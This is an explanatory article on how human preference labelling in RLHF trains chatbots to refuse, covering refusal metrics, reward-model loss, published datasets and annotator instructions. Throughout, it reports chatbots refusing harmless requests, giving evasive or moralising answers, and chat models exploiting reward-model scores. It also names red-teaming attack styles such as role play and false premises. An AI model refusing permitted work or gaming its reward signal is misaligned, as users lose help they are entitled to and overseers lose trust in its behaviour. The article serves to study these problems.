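# How Human Feedback Labelling Trains Chatbots to Refuse

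## Refusals and how human ratings train them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests and decline the rest. For example, they will usually politely refuse to help plan a bank robbery. Much of this behaviour comes from the work of annotators, whom the developer pays to write prompts and to compare, rate or write answers. The developer trains a second model on their judgements so that it can score answers nobody has looked at, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators' preferences therefore affect which requests the chatbot refuses, including some harmless ones.

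### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is an answer in which the chatbot declines all or part of a request. Researchers disagree about which answers count. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues include partial refusals and count a doubtful answer as a refusal if a large enough share of annotators call it one. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of the example answers used in safety training, uses a wider definition that includes answers that look helpful but withhold what the user asked for, and answers that dwell on risks without addressing the request.

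Counting partial refusals as refusals can double a chatbot's measured refusal rate. *XSTest* (2023), which introduced a test suite for refusals of harmless prompts, found that one configuration of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 14% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 15.6%, for a combined rate of 29.6%.

Some refusals do not come from the chatbot's training, although they look the same to the user. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the notorious refusals of early chatbots came partly from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Many chat products now also have separate filters that can stop a prompt before it reaches the main model.

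A chatbot may decline a request because it should not help or because it cannot. Von Recum and colleagues list 16 categories of refusal. Their "should not" categories include requests that would break the law, invade someone's privacy or produce explicit material, along with anything the system prompt rules out. Their "cannot" categories include asking a text-only model for a picture, asking about events later than the training data, and asking for a fix to a program that the user forgot to paste in. Some requests fall under both, such as asking a text-only model for a graphic image. The wording of a refusal often doesn't show which kind it is, since "I can't help with that" fits either. Many refusals in public training data also give no reason, so an annotator has to infer one from the request. Safety labels concern the "should not" kind. A more capable model, or one with web search, needs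 fewer "cannot" refusals, but it should still refuse to help with a robbery.

### Two errors and two rates

A chatbot can fail by giving an unsafe answer, one with content that the developer's written policy forbids. It can also fail by refusing a request it should have answered, which is called a false refusal or, in many papers, an "over-refusal". Lambert reprints a typical example from a 2023 chatbot. A user typed "i want to know how to kill linux process", a routine computing task, and the chatbot declined to advise on harming "Linux processes or any other living being". Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, like this one, are called borderline prompts, and test-makers write thousands of them.

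Each error has its own rate:

- unsafe-answer rate = unsafe answers ÷ all answers to a set of harmful prompts
- false-refusal rate = refusals ÷ all answers to a set of harmless prompts

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) write the same quantities as conditional probabilities, P(unsafe answer | toxic prompt) and P(refusal | benign prompt).

Neither number means much alone. A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message has an unsafe-answer rate of 0%, but it is useless because its false-refusal rate is 100%. A program that never refuses has a false-refusal rate of 0%, but it gives an unsafe answer whenever it is able to. A single refusal rate over a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts is also a poor guide, because both correct and false refusals raise it.

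Al Hasan and Biswas measured both rates for 21 models whose weights are public. These are five of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around borderline prompts:

| Model | False-refusal rate | Unsafe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen had low rates of both. Across all 21 models, the two rates were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03).

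*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports something closer to a trade-off. Among its four models, those that seldom refused safe prompts also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused safe prompts most often, and it also refused the largest share of unsafe prompts (90.85%). Four models are too few to settle much, but the larger audit does not show that a developer can reduce one error without increasing the other, either. It compares models from many developers, who used different data and took different amounts of care, so a trade-off could still appear when one developer adds safety training to one model.

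The rates also depend on the prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD, a set of mostly innocuous prompts drawn from Wikipedia. None of these is the rate an ordinary user would see. The audit used two other models as judges. Their verdicts matched closely on false refusals but much less on which answers were unsafe, so the right-hand column of the table is less reliable.

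### From pretrained model to chatbot

The standard sequence of training steps comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built from its earlier GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in detail.

Building a chatbot begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. At this stage, people contribute the text itself. A pretrained model continues a document and does not reliably answer the user. When Lambert gives the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The objective of predicting the next word does not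 single out harmful requests for different treatment.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators write the kind of answers the developer wants, and the model trains on them with the same next-word objective until it imitates them. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had also written. If the example answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal, the model learns to imitate a refusal. However, SFT doesn't include examples of answers to avoid.

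An annotator reads several answers to one prompt and judges which is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking orders every pair of answers, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts. When a prompt is harmful, one answer in a pair may refuse and the other comply, and the annotator's choice between them is then a safety label.

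The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the annotator's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen is the score of the answer that the annotator preferred, r_rejected is the score of the other answer, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests in which each item has a strength p and item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns that fraction into σ(r_i − r_j). So σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the reward model's estimate of the chance that an annotator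 prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one.

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email, and the reward model scores a refusal at 2.0 and an unsafe answer at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the annotator will choose the refusal is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If the annotator chose the refusal, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator chose the unsafe answer, the gap becomes −1.5, σ(−1.5) is about 0.18, and the loss is about 1.70.

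Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. The push on the score gap equals one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.18 for the annotator who chose the refusal and 0.82 for the one who chose the unsafe answer. The unexpected label therefore pushes more than four times as hard as the expected one, whether the annotator chose it for a good reason or by mistake.

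When annotators disagree, the best gap between the two scores depends on how they split. If four in five prefer the refusal, the average loss is lowest when the refusal scores log 4, or about 1.39, above the other answer, because the sigmoid of that gap is 0.8. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would produce the same losses as 2.0 and 0.5. A reward score therefore doesn't measure safety on an absolute scale. OpenAI chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that its annotators' own example answers averaged zero.

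The last step is reinforcement learning. The chat model, as the model in training may now be called, receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the chat model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. On the phishing prompt, refusals at 2.0 gain ground from unsafe answers at 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

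reward = r − β log(P_chat / P_SFT)

P_chat and P_SFT are the probabilities that the chat model and the original SFT model assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for answers that the chat model assigns a much higher probability than the SFT model does. This makes the chat model less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well.

OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The annotators had judged only a limited set of answers, and the reward model generalises from those judgements to score everything the chat model produces. A preference about phishing emails can therefore affect how the chat model answers a question about spam filters.

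### Where the method came from, and where it stands

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and later on chatbots. Two 2022 papers set the pattern for chatbots, but only one of them trained a model to refuse.

InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even for potentially harmful requests. They left refusal to later work, partly because the harm in an answer depends on where somebody uses it. For the final evaluation, they had annotators put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. The finished model followed most instructions, including harmful ones. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

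*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, with 44,000 and 42,000 in the base dataset. For the harmlessness data, workers wrote adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out unsafe answers. The team skipped SFT on human-written answers. Their models learned to decline harmful requests, but many earlier versions also gave exaggerated refusals to anything remotely sensitive. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because answering a harmful prompt with "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good score, and is easier to learn than being helpful.

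The two projects differed in too many ways to count as a controlled experiment. But they used similar training methods with different labels, and their models ended up treating harmful requests in opposite ways.

By late 2026, human comparisons are one of several training signals. Lambert, in the edition of 29 November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. Post-training also includes SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Developers also use judgements made by models, though Lambert says these have not fully replaced human data.

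It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of a current chatbot's refusing comes from human comparisons, because companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage and publish little about it. Von Recum and colleagues had to use public datasets to study the refusals in training data. The refusals they gathered included none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, a subject on which commercial chatbots presumably refuse many requests.

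## How annotators' judgements are collected

Each comparison an annotator makes becomes a short record in a dataset. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta produced these records for its chat model. An annotator types a prompt, such as the paper's example "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars", and two versions of the chat model each write an answer. Suppose one writes the email and the other declines. The annotator picks the refusal, marks it "significantly better", and records that the refusal is safe and the email is not. Meta stores the prompt, the chosen answer, the rejected answer, the strength of the preference and the safety label. If the prompt came partway through a conversation, the record includes the earlier turns too.

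Meta's annotators first wrote safe answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After collecting a few thousand, Touvron and colleagues noticed that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so they switched entirely to comparisons.

Other developers do nearly every step differently. Some of the differences affect what a reward model can learn about refusing.

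### Where the prompts come from

Many safety prompts come from annotators who are trying to make the model misbehave. Meta asked its annotators to combine a risky topic with a style of attack. The three categories of topics were crime, hateful or harmful activities (including self-harm and eating disorders), and questions that need a professional's advice, such as medical or legal ones. The styles of attack included false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English.

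Anthropic let its workers hold open-ended conversations with the model, in which they tried to provoke it at each turn. Bai and colleagues sent their regular workers suggestions, such as pretending that the model had given useful tips the day before on robbing a bank and asking for more, or pasting in a list of curse words and asking what comes next.

A developer can also reuse prompts that others collected. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew on more than 28,000 red-teaming prompts for *BeaverTails*, a dataset from Peking University. Many of the prompts came from conversations that Anthropic had published. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context where the question was too short to make sense alone. This simplifies labelling but leaves out attacks that build up over several turns.

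For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a moderation model, a classifier that detects unsafe content, to gather about 6,700 conversations, each ending with a user message. They deliberately included borderline prompts, such as requests to classify a piece of hateful text without producing more. Annotators judged that the model should answer 2,679 of the training prompts and give another 2,679 a hard refusal, meaning a short apology and a statement that it can't help. They judged that 513 others needed a soft refusal, a more tailored reply that still declines, for example to someone asking about methods of self-harm.

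Even deciding which prompts are harmless takes judgement. OpenAI's annotators disagreed with about 15% of the automatic labels that marked a prompt as one to answer.

The source of the prompts matters because a refusal is a mistake only when the prompt deserves an answer. Annotators who are told to provoke unsafe answers will write few such prompts. If a dataset is built only from their prompts, annotators will often prefer refusals to unsafe answers but rarely prefer helpful answers to refusals. OpenAI's mixture allowed more comparisons that favor helpful answers over refusals, since nearly half of its training prompts deserved an answer.

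Annotators labelling prompts from real users have to guess what the user meant, whereas someone who writes an adversarial prompt knows what they meant by it.

### How the candidate answers are sampled

A comparison is useful only if the answers differ, so developers try to make them vary. If both answers refuse in the same words, the annotator's choice between them is close to random.

Meta took its two answers from different variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Anthropic took its two answers from the same model or from two different ones. For part of its data, Anthropic used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers (usually 16) and a reward model trained on earlier comparisons picks the best. Workers, many of whom earned a fixed amount per task, pointed out that this slowed the chat, and Anthropic raised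 their pay to compensate.

The Peking University team generated answers with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, at a high temperature of 1.5. Most prompts in their first release had three answers and about a fifth had six. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) chose Alpaca-7B for a related project, *Safe RLHF*, partly because it could give both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. A model that always refused would have given annotators little to compare.

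OpenAI let the annotators sample the answers themselves. They could use a model trained only to be helpful and add a system prompt to make it refuse well. For each prompt, they collected four answers and tried to get a range from good to bad, resampling individual answers if necessary. Mu and colleagues still found too few bad refusals of harmless prompts for annotators to mark as mistakes, and had to add some by hand.

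### What the annotator records

Anthropic's format was the simplest. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and marked a scale running from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. In the red-teaming version, the worker chose the more harmful answer. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a strong preference for a refusal counted no more than a mild one.

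Late in the project, some workers could also rewrite an answer, and Anthropic recorded the rewritten version as better than the original. Anthropic was collecting only helpfulness data by then, so the harmlessness comparisons include no rewritten refusals.

Meta's annotators had to choose one of two answers and then say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used these ratings in training by changing the reward model's loss so that a "significantly better" answer had to outscore the other by a wider margin than a "slightly better" one. This raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons only slightly, from 62.5% to at most 63.0%.

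In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, annotators rated each of the four answers from 1 to 7. They also supplied an "ideal" answer, either by copying one of the four or by writing their own. The developer can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing answers with different scores. For example, ratings of 7, 5, 5 and 1 give five comparisons, because the tied pair gives none. OpenAI also used the ideal answers as examples for SFT. Ratings show how much better one answer is than another, which a single choice between two answers does not. A clumsy refusal rated 5 and an unsafe answer rated 1 are both worse than the ideal, but the ratings show that the unsafe answer is much worse.

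The Peking University format separates two questions that the other formats can mix together: how well an answer serves the user, and how much harm it could do. Annotation has two stages:

1. An annotator reads one question with one answer and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
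2. An annotator sees several answers to the same question, with their safety labels, and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Annotators judge the question and answer together, so a nasty question with a sensible answer can be safe. They also state how certain they are. If a safety label from the first stage looks wrong, they can flag it, and the research team then checks it.

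The two rankings often conflict. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to make methamphetamine. Detailed, accurate instructions would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness, and a refusal would do the reverse. If annotators gave only one ranking, each would have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and their decisions would differ. Separate rankings let the developer set that balance later, during training. Dai and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more often when they judged the two separately.

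At Peking University, an annotator judged each pair of answers separately on helpfulness and safety. Meta also separated the two, but it made them different tasks, each with its own instructions.

### When both answers are safe, or both are unsafe

The scam email is a clear case because one answer is safe and the other is not. Most of Meta's safety comparisons did not pair a safe answer with an unsafe one. The table shows how the comparisons divided, and how often Meta's safety reward model picked the same answer as the annotator on held-out comparisons. Random guessing would match the annotator 50% of the time.

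| Safety label | Share of safety comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer is safe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both answers are safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both answers are unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

The reward model learned to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones very well, but on the other 82% of comparisons it did only a little better than chance. Some of this weak performance probably comes from the annotators rather than the model, since Touvron and colleagues note that people's preferences are more subjective when two answers are similar.

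The 18% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer teach a chatbot most directly when to refuse, but only if the safe answer is a refusal. The safe answer could instead be a careful reply to a medical question, and the unsafe one a reckless reply.

Pairs with two safe answers can train the reward model to distinguish better refusals from worse ones, for instance to score a refusal that offers some useful information above one that lectures. Pairs containing a false refusal also belong in this group. If a user asks how to kill a Linux process, giving the command and refusing are both safe, and an annotator who prefers the command trains the reward model to score the refusal lower. Because neither answer is dangerous, these pairs can't train the reward model to penalise dangerous compliance.

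However, Meta told its safety annotators to choose the safest answer, which gives them little reason to prefer the command. Their prompts were also meant to be adversarial, so few were probably harmless. The label records whether each answer is safe, not whether it is a refusal, so the 47% figure does not measure how many of these pairs could have taught anything about false refusals. Meta partly made up for this by mixing 10% helpfulness data into the safety reward model's training data, which especially helped accuracy on pairs with two safe answers.

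The reward model can learn from a pair of unsafe answers that one is worse than the other, for example that a finished scam email is more harmful than a vague description of the scam. But it cannot learn from that comparison alone that both are unacceptable, and the pair contains no acceptable refusal for it to prefer. Training on the comparison uses only the gap between the two scores, so the reward model could fit it perfectly while giving both answers high scores.

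The safety label fills that gap. Meta added a term to the reward model's loss that directly trains the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. With this term, the share of unsafe answers that scored below zero rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while accuracy on the comparisons barely changed, from 63.7% to 64.5%. So when both answers in a pair are unsafe, the label may be more useful than the annotator's choice between them. Dai and colleagues also use their safety labels in training, alongside the rankings.

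In the fourth possible case, the annotator prefers an unsafe answer to a safe one. Meta excluded these pairs, reasoning that people will also prefer the safer answer. This removes some mistakes but can also remove useful evidence. Suppose an annotator sees the Linux command and a refusal, prefers the command, but wrongly labels it unsafe because it contains the word "kill". Meta's rule would discard the whole comparison, including the correct judgement that the refusal was worse.

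The Peking University team had a similar rule that a harmless answer always ranks above a harmful one for harmlessness. The team collected a separate helpfulness ranking, so the data still include the annotator's judgement of which answer was more useful.

### How large the datasets are

The published datasets differ greatly in size, and they don't all count the same thing.

| Dataset | Size | Contents |
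|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmlessness (2022) | 43,966 comparisons | Red-teaming conversations |
| Meta, for Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 comparisons | Safety and helpfulness combined |
| BeaverTails (2023) | 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness | Single questions, mostly adversarial |
| OpenAI (2024) | About 6,700 prompts with four rated answers each | Harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts |

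Meta's total is about 32 times Anthropic's, but this overstates the difference in safety data because most of Meta's comparisons were probably about helpfulness. In one experiment on the effect of safety data, Meta's full set of safety examples numbered about 100,000, compared with about 900,000 for helpfulness. Meta's examples were also longer, averaging about 800 tokens against about 150 for Anthropic's harmlessness data.

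The number of judgements can also make a dataset look more varied than it is. BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels, but they cover 99,734 different question-answer pairs, because about three people labelled each pair. Those pairs come from only 16,851 prompts. The repeated labels help average out individual mistakes, but they add no information about requests missing from the dataset.

OpenAI's set is small by comparison. It made up about 1% of the reward model's training data after the team added its existing helpfulness comparisons. However, the annotators worked from detailed written policies, and each prompt had several ratings and an ideal answer.

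### Why Meta collected in weekly rounds

Meta gathered its comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and the existing ones got faster. Every few batches, Meta trained a better reward model, used it to train a better chat model, and had annotators compare the new chat model's answers.

Annotators compare fresh answers from the latest chat model to keep the reward model up to date, because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. An early chat model might write a scam email half the time when asked, so early comparisons mostly teach the reward model to prefer refusing to complying. A later chat model might always refuse, but sometimes with a long, moralising lecture. If the reward model has seen few such lectures, its scores for them are unreliable, and the chat model may learn to produce whatever those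 scores happen to favour. Touvron and colleagues warn that the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model's answers change in this way.

Meta asked annotators for fairly simple prompts in the early rounds and harder ones later. As the answers improved, annotators marked more and more pairs "negligibly better/unsure", because they were choosing between two good answers.

The prompts also have to change as the model improves. Dai and colleagues at Peking University ran three rounds of collection and training. By the second round, their model could already handle many of the original safety prompts, so they had researchers attack the model and added the prompts that drew unsafe answers. Without new attacks, a later round would mostly collect pairs of safe answers.

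Anthropic also updated its models roughly weekly, for about five weeks, but those rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming ones. Nearly all of its harmlessness comparisons came from its initial model, before any training on human preferences, so its final chat model learned to refuse from judgements of a much earlier model's answers. If the later models had begun refusing too much, these comparisons would have contained few examples for workers to mark down.

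### Who does the work

Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's early data from a small group of people. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated enough, and hired others through the freelance site Upwork. They paid this regular group of about 30 well above California's minimum wage and talked to them daily.

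A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red-teaming and worked less regularly. Some of the harmlessness labels therefore probably came from people Anthropic knew less well. Of the 115 people in this pool who answered a survey, 94 were white and none gave an age under 25. A handful of prolific workers can strongly influence a dataset like this. If one of them dislikes refusals that mention the law, the reward model may learn to score those refusals lower.

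The Chinese datasets came from a more conventional workforce. Ji and colleagues used more than 70 annotators, all with a college-level education and good English. For the related Safe RLHF project, average pay under the contract was between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average, and annotators worked eight-hour weekdays. OpenAI's annotators in the 2024 experiment had spent several months labelling similar safety prompts.

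Human rating was still a large operation in 2026. Drawing on internal documents he had obtained, Joseph Cox of the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of candidate answers.

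The older formats did not include this summary, but it makes sense here because the contractor did not write the prompt and has to work out what the user meant. The dashboard sometimes also shows a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where they live. OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details, but it acknowledges that some of these details get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

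Project Lily's documented aims are about tone, sycophancy and helpfulness. Under its instructions, answers should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and contractors train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Contractors are instructed to escalate any task that raises a possible safety concern. The project is good evidence of how contractors make judgements and that human judgements still feed into a leading chatbot on a large scale, but it is not evidence that these contractors decide what ChatGPT should refuse.

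## What annotators are told about refusing

Some annotators choose between two answers using a one-sentence instruction, while others work from a rulebook of more than 200 pages. The wording of the instructions matters most when both answers are safe. For example, if a user asks for help with a robbery, one answer may refuse in eight words and another may explain at length why the chatbot won't help. Developers have disagreed about which is better, and Anthropic changed its instructions on this during 2022.

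### Choosing the more harmful answer

Anthropic deliberately left the definition of harm to its workers. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method rather than settle what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that varied judgements from many people would be about as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. Anthropic mainly told red-teaming workers to provoke the model and then choose the more harmful of its two answers.

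For a single pair of answers, this instruction loses no information about which is better. If A is more harmful than B, the developer can record B as the better answer. But the conversation then continues from the answer the worker chose, which is the more harmful one. Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery, and one answer offers tips while the other declines and asks whether the user is in money trouble. The worker picks the tips and the next two answers follow on from them, so the dataset never includes the conversation in which the chatbot talks to the user about debt.

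Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". This data could not teach that behaviour because the comparisons showed the reward model what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, included no examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request.

The instruction also gave workers little reason to distinguish a good refusal from a poor one. Workers were looking for the more harmful answer, so they had no obvious choice when neither was harmful. Anthropic discarded the comparisons where the worker's preference was weakest, which may have removed many pairs of refusals.

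The scores during training fit this explanation. On red-teaming prompts, the chat model's harmlessness scores climbed to the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples. Its helpfulness scores stayed well within that data's range. At this stage, many of Anthropic's models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which changed the balance of training but did not add the missing examples.

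Anthropic gave this instruction because it was also studying how badly its models could behave, and continuing from the worse answer let workers explore that thoroughly. Bai and colleagues advised developers who mainly want a harmless chatbot to have workers choose the better answer instead.

In early versions of the experiment, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful answer, and they often recorded the wrong choice. One way to avoid this is to give the two jobs to different people. The Peking University annotators, for example, mostly judged answers to prompts that somebody else had written.

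### Rewarding evasive answers

Later in 2022, Anthropic reported that its assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable prompt it could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper about replacing human harm labels with a model's judgements, attributes this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

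The paper describes those workers' task in two ways. In the main text, they choose the more harmless answer, but a footnote mentions an instruction to choose the more harmful one, which matches the original account of the dataset. Either instruction could favour evasion, because workers can safely choose an evasive answer as the more harmless one and will rarely choose it as the more harmful one.

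For their new comparison tests, Bai and colleagues told raters that when two answers were similarly harmless, they should prefer the more thoughtful and open one to the more evasive one. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels still scored as more harmless than one trained only on helpfulness labels, but its lead was much smaller than in the earlier paper. Its harmlessness score also fell late in training. The researchers suspected that the model was becoming more evasive and that raters were now marking it down for this.

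These results show how instructions can change a model's grade, but not how they change what it learns, because the new wording applied only to the tests. The reward model trained on human harm labels still used comparisons from the earlier period. Anthropic had also switched its workforce from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to Surge AI and improved its pretrained models, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

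The new instruction also helped the method the paper was promoting. Anthropic had designed its new model to explain its refusals, and raters were now told to prefer explanations. Wanting explanations from a chatbot is reasonable, but the resulting "harmlessness" score partly measures how well a model explains itself.

### Fuller instructions at Meta and OpenAI

According to Touvron and colleagues, Meta told its Llama 2 annotators that a good answer should first address any immediate danger, then explain the risks to the user, and finally add further information if possible. The company also listed kinds of answer to avoid, such as those that enable crime or dangerous behaviour, and revised the guidelines as it found new risks.

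Suppose a user has accidentally taken a double dose of blood-pressure medicine and asks whether to skip the next one. Under Meta's outline, a good answer would first give the symptoms that call for emergency help, then explain the danger of low blood pressure and suggest how to get advice from a pharmacist.

None of those steps is a refusal. The outline suits a worried patient better than someone who wants a scam email, because the scammer is in no immediate danger and probably already understands the risks. An annotator who follows the outline literally may reward a chatbot for explaining risks to people who don't need the explanation.

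OpenAI's annotators in the 2024 experiment used two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories, and the behaviour policy assigns each category a response: a hard refusal, a soft refusal or a full answer. An annotator therefore has to classify the prompt before judging any answer to it. Mu and colleagues used a simplified example policy with four areas. (OpenAI sets out the intended behaviour of its real chatbots in its Model Spec.)

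| Area | Requests to decline | Requests to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | Illegal sexual content (hard refusal) | Classifying, translating or summarising a text |
| Hate speech | Hateful statements and requests (hard refusal) | Summaries of historical events |
| Criminal advice | Instructions for wrongdoing, such as a malware program (hard refusal) | News articles and historical summaries |
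| Self-harm | A stated wish to self-harm, or a request for methods (soft refusal) | Fiction, general discussion and recovery |

The right-hand column covers borderline prompts and is meant to prevent false refusals. For example, a user who wants a story whose main character dies by suicide should get the story, while a user who expresses a wish to die should get a soft refusal.

Some of the policy's classifications are hard to predict. For example, it classes the remark "American people are so dumb" as hateful content, which calls for a hard refusal. Without the policy, many annotators would probably accept a mild reply that disagreed with the user. The policy also has no category that clearly covers ordinary erotic fiction about adults, so an annotator who met such a request would have to guess.

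A perfect hard refusal contains only an apology and a statement of inability, while a perfect soft refusal acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to get help. Under the rules that Mu and colleagues wrote for an automatic grader, based on the same behaviour policy, a soft refusal must include advice to see a professional, but the same advice is a fault in a hard refusal.

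### Rating three answers

On OpenAI's 1-to-7 scale, the simplified rule for a hard refusal is to give a perfect one 7, deduct a point for each undesirable quality, and give any answer with forbidden content 1. Here is how it applies to three answers to a user who asks how to create a bomb:

| Answer | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, but I can't help you with that." | 7 | It has an apology and a statement of inability, and nothing else. |
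| A longer apology in which the chatbot says it does not want to help with dangerous weapons, describes its role, and offers other help | About 5 | It loses one point for a judgemental tone and one for unnecessary length. |
| An answer that begins "Here's how to make a bomb" and gives instructions | 1 | It contains forbidden content. |

The first two answers come from models that OpenAI trained, and the third expands an example of forbidden content from the paper. Mu and colleagues call the first answer ideal and the second a "bad judgy refusal". The numbers come from applying their simplified rule.

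The middle rating is the least certain. Another annotator might deduct a further point because the chatbot talks about what it wants, and claiming to have personal feelings or opinions is also undesirable. Taken literally, the simplified rule would give a refusal with six faults a 1, the lowest score and the same as instructions for a bomb.

Other developers' instructions could reverse the order of the first two answers. Anthropic's raters in the later tests would probably have preferred the longer refusal because it gives a reason. The longer refusal also fits Meta's outline better, since the short one explains no risks and adds no information. Anthropic's original red-teaming workers had no instruction that ranked one above the other. The bomb recipe would be the worst answer under all these instructions.

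An explanation shows the user why the chatbot declined and what might be acceptable instead, and Anthropic valued that openness. OpenAI wanted to avoid long refusals that criticise the user. Deciding whether to explain is harder when the chatbot has misunderstood a harmless request, because an explanation may help the user correct the mistake, but a judgemental one insults somebody who has done nothing wrong.

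### When the instructions leave gaps

When instructions don't cover a case, annotators rely on their own habits. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues on requests about self-harm, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Their aim was sensible, but they seem to have assumed the user was in the United States. A chat model trained on their choices may give the same number to a user in Kenya.

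The habit may also come from sources other than annotators. An OpenAI model trained only on helpfulness data, with no safety labels, also gave a US hotline number when a user asked about suicide. It may have learned this from its other training data.

Under OpenAI's rules for an ideal soft refusal, the chatbot should encourage the user to seek professional help without giving specific resources such as links or phone numbers. This works in every country, but a user in the United States doesn't get a number that might have been useful. A different rule could require the chatbot to give a local number when it knows where the user is. Annotators would then have to check whether the chatbot knew the location and whether the number was right.

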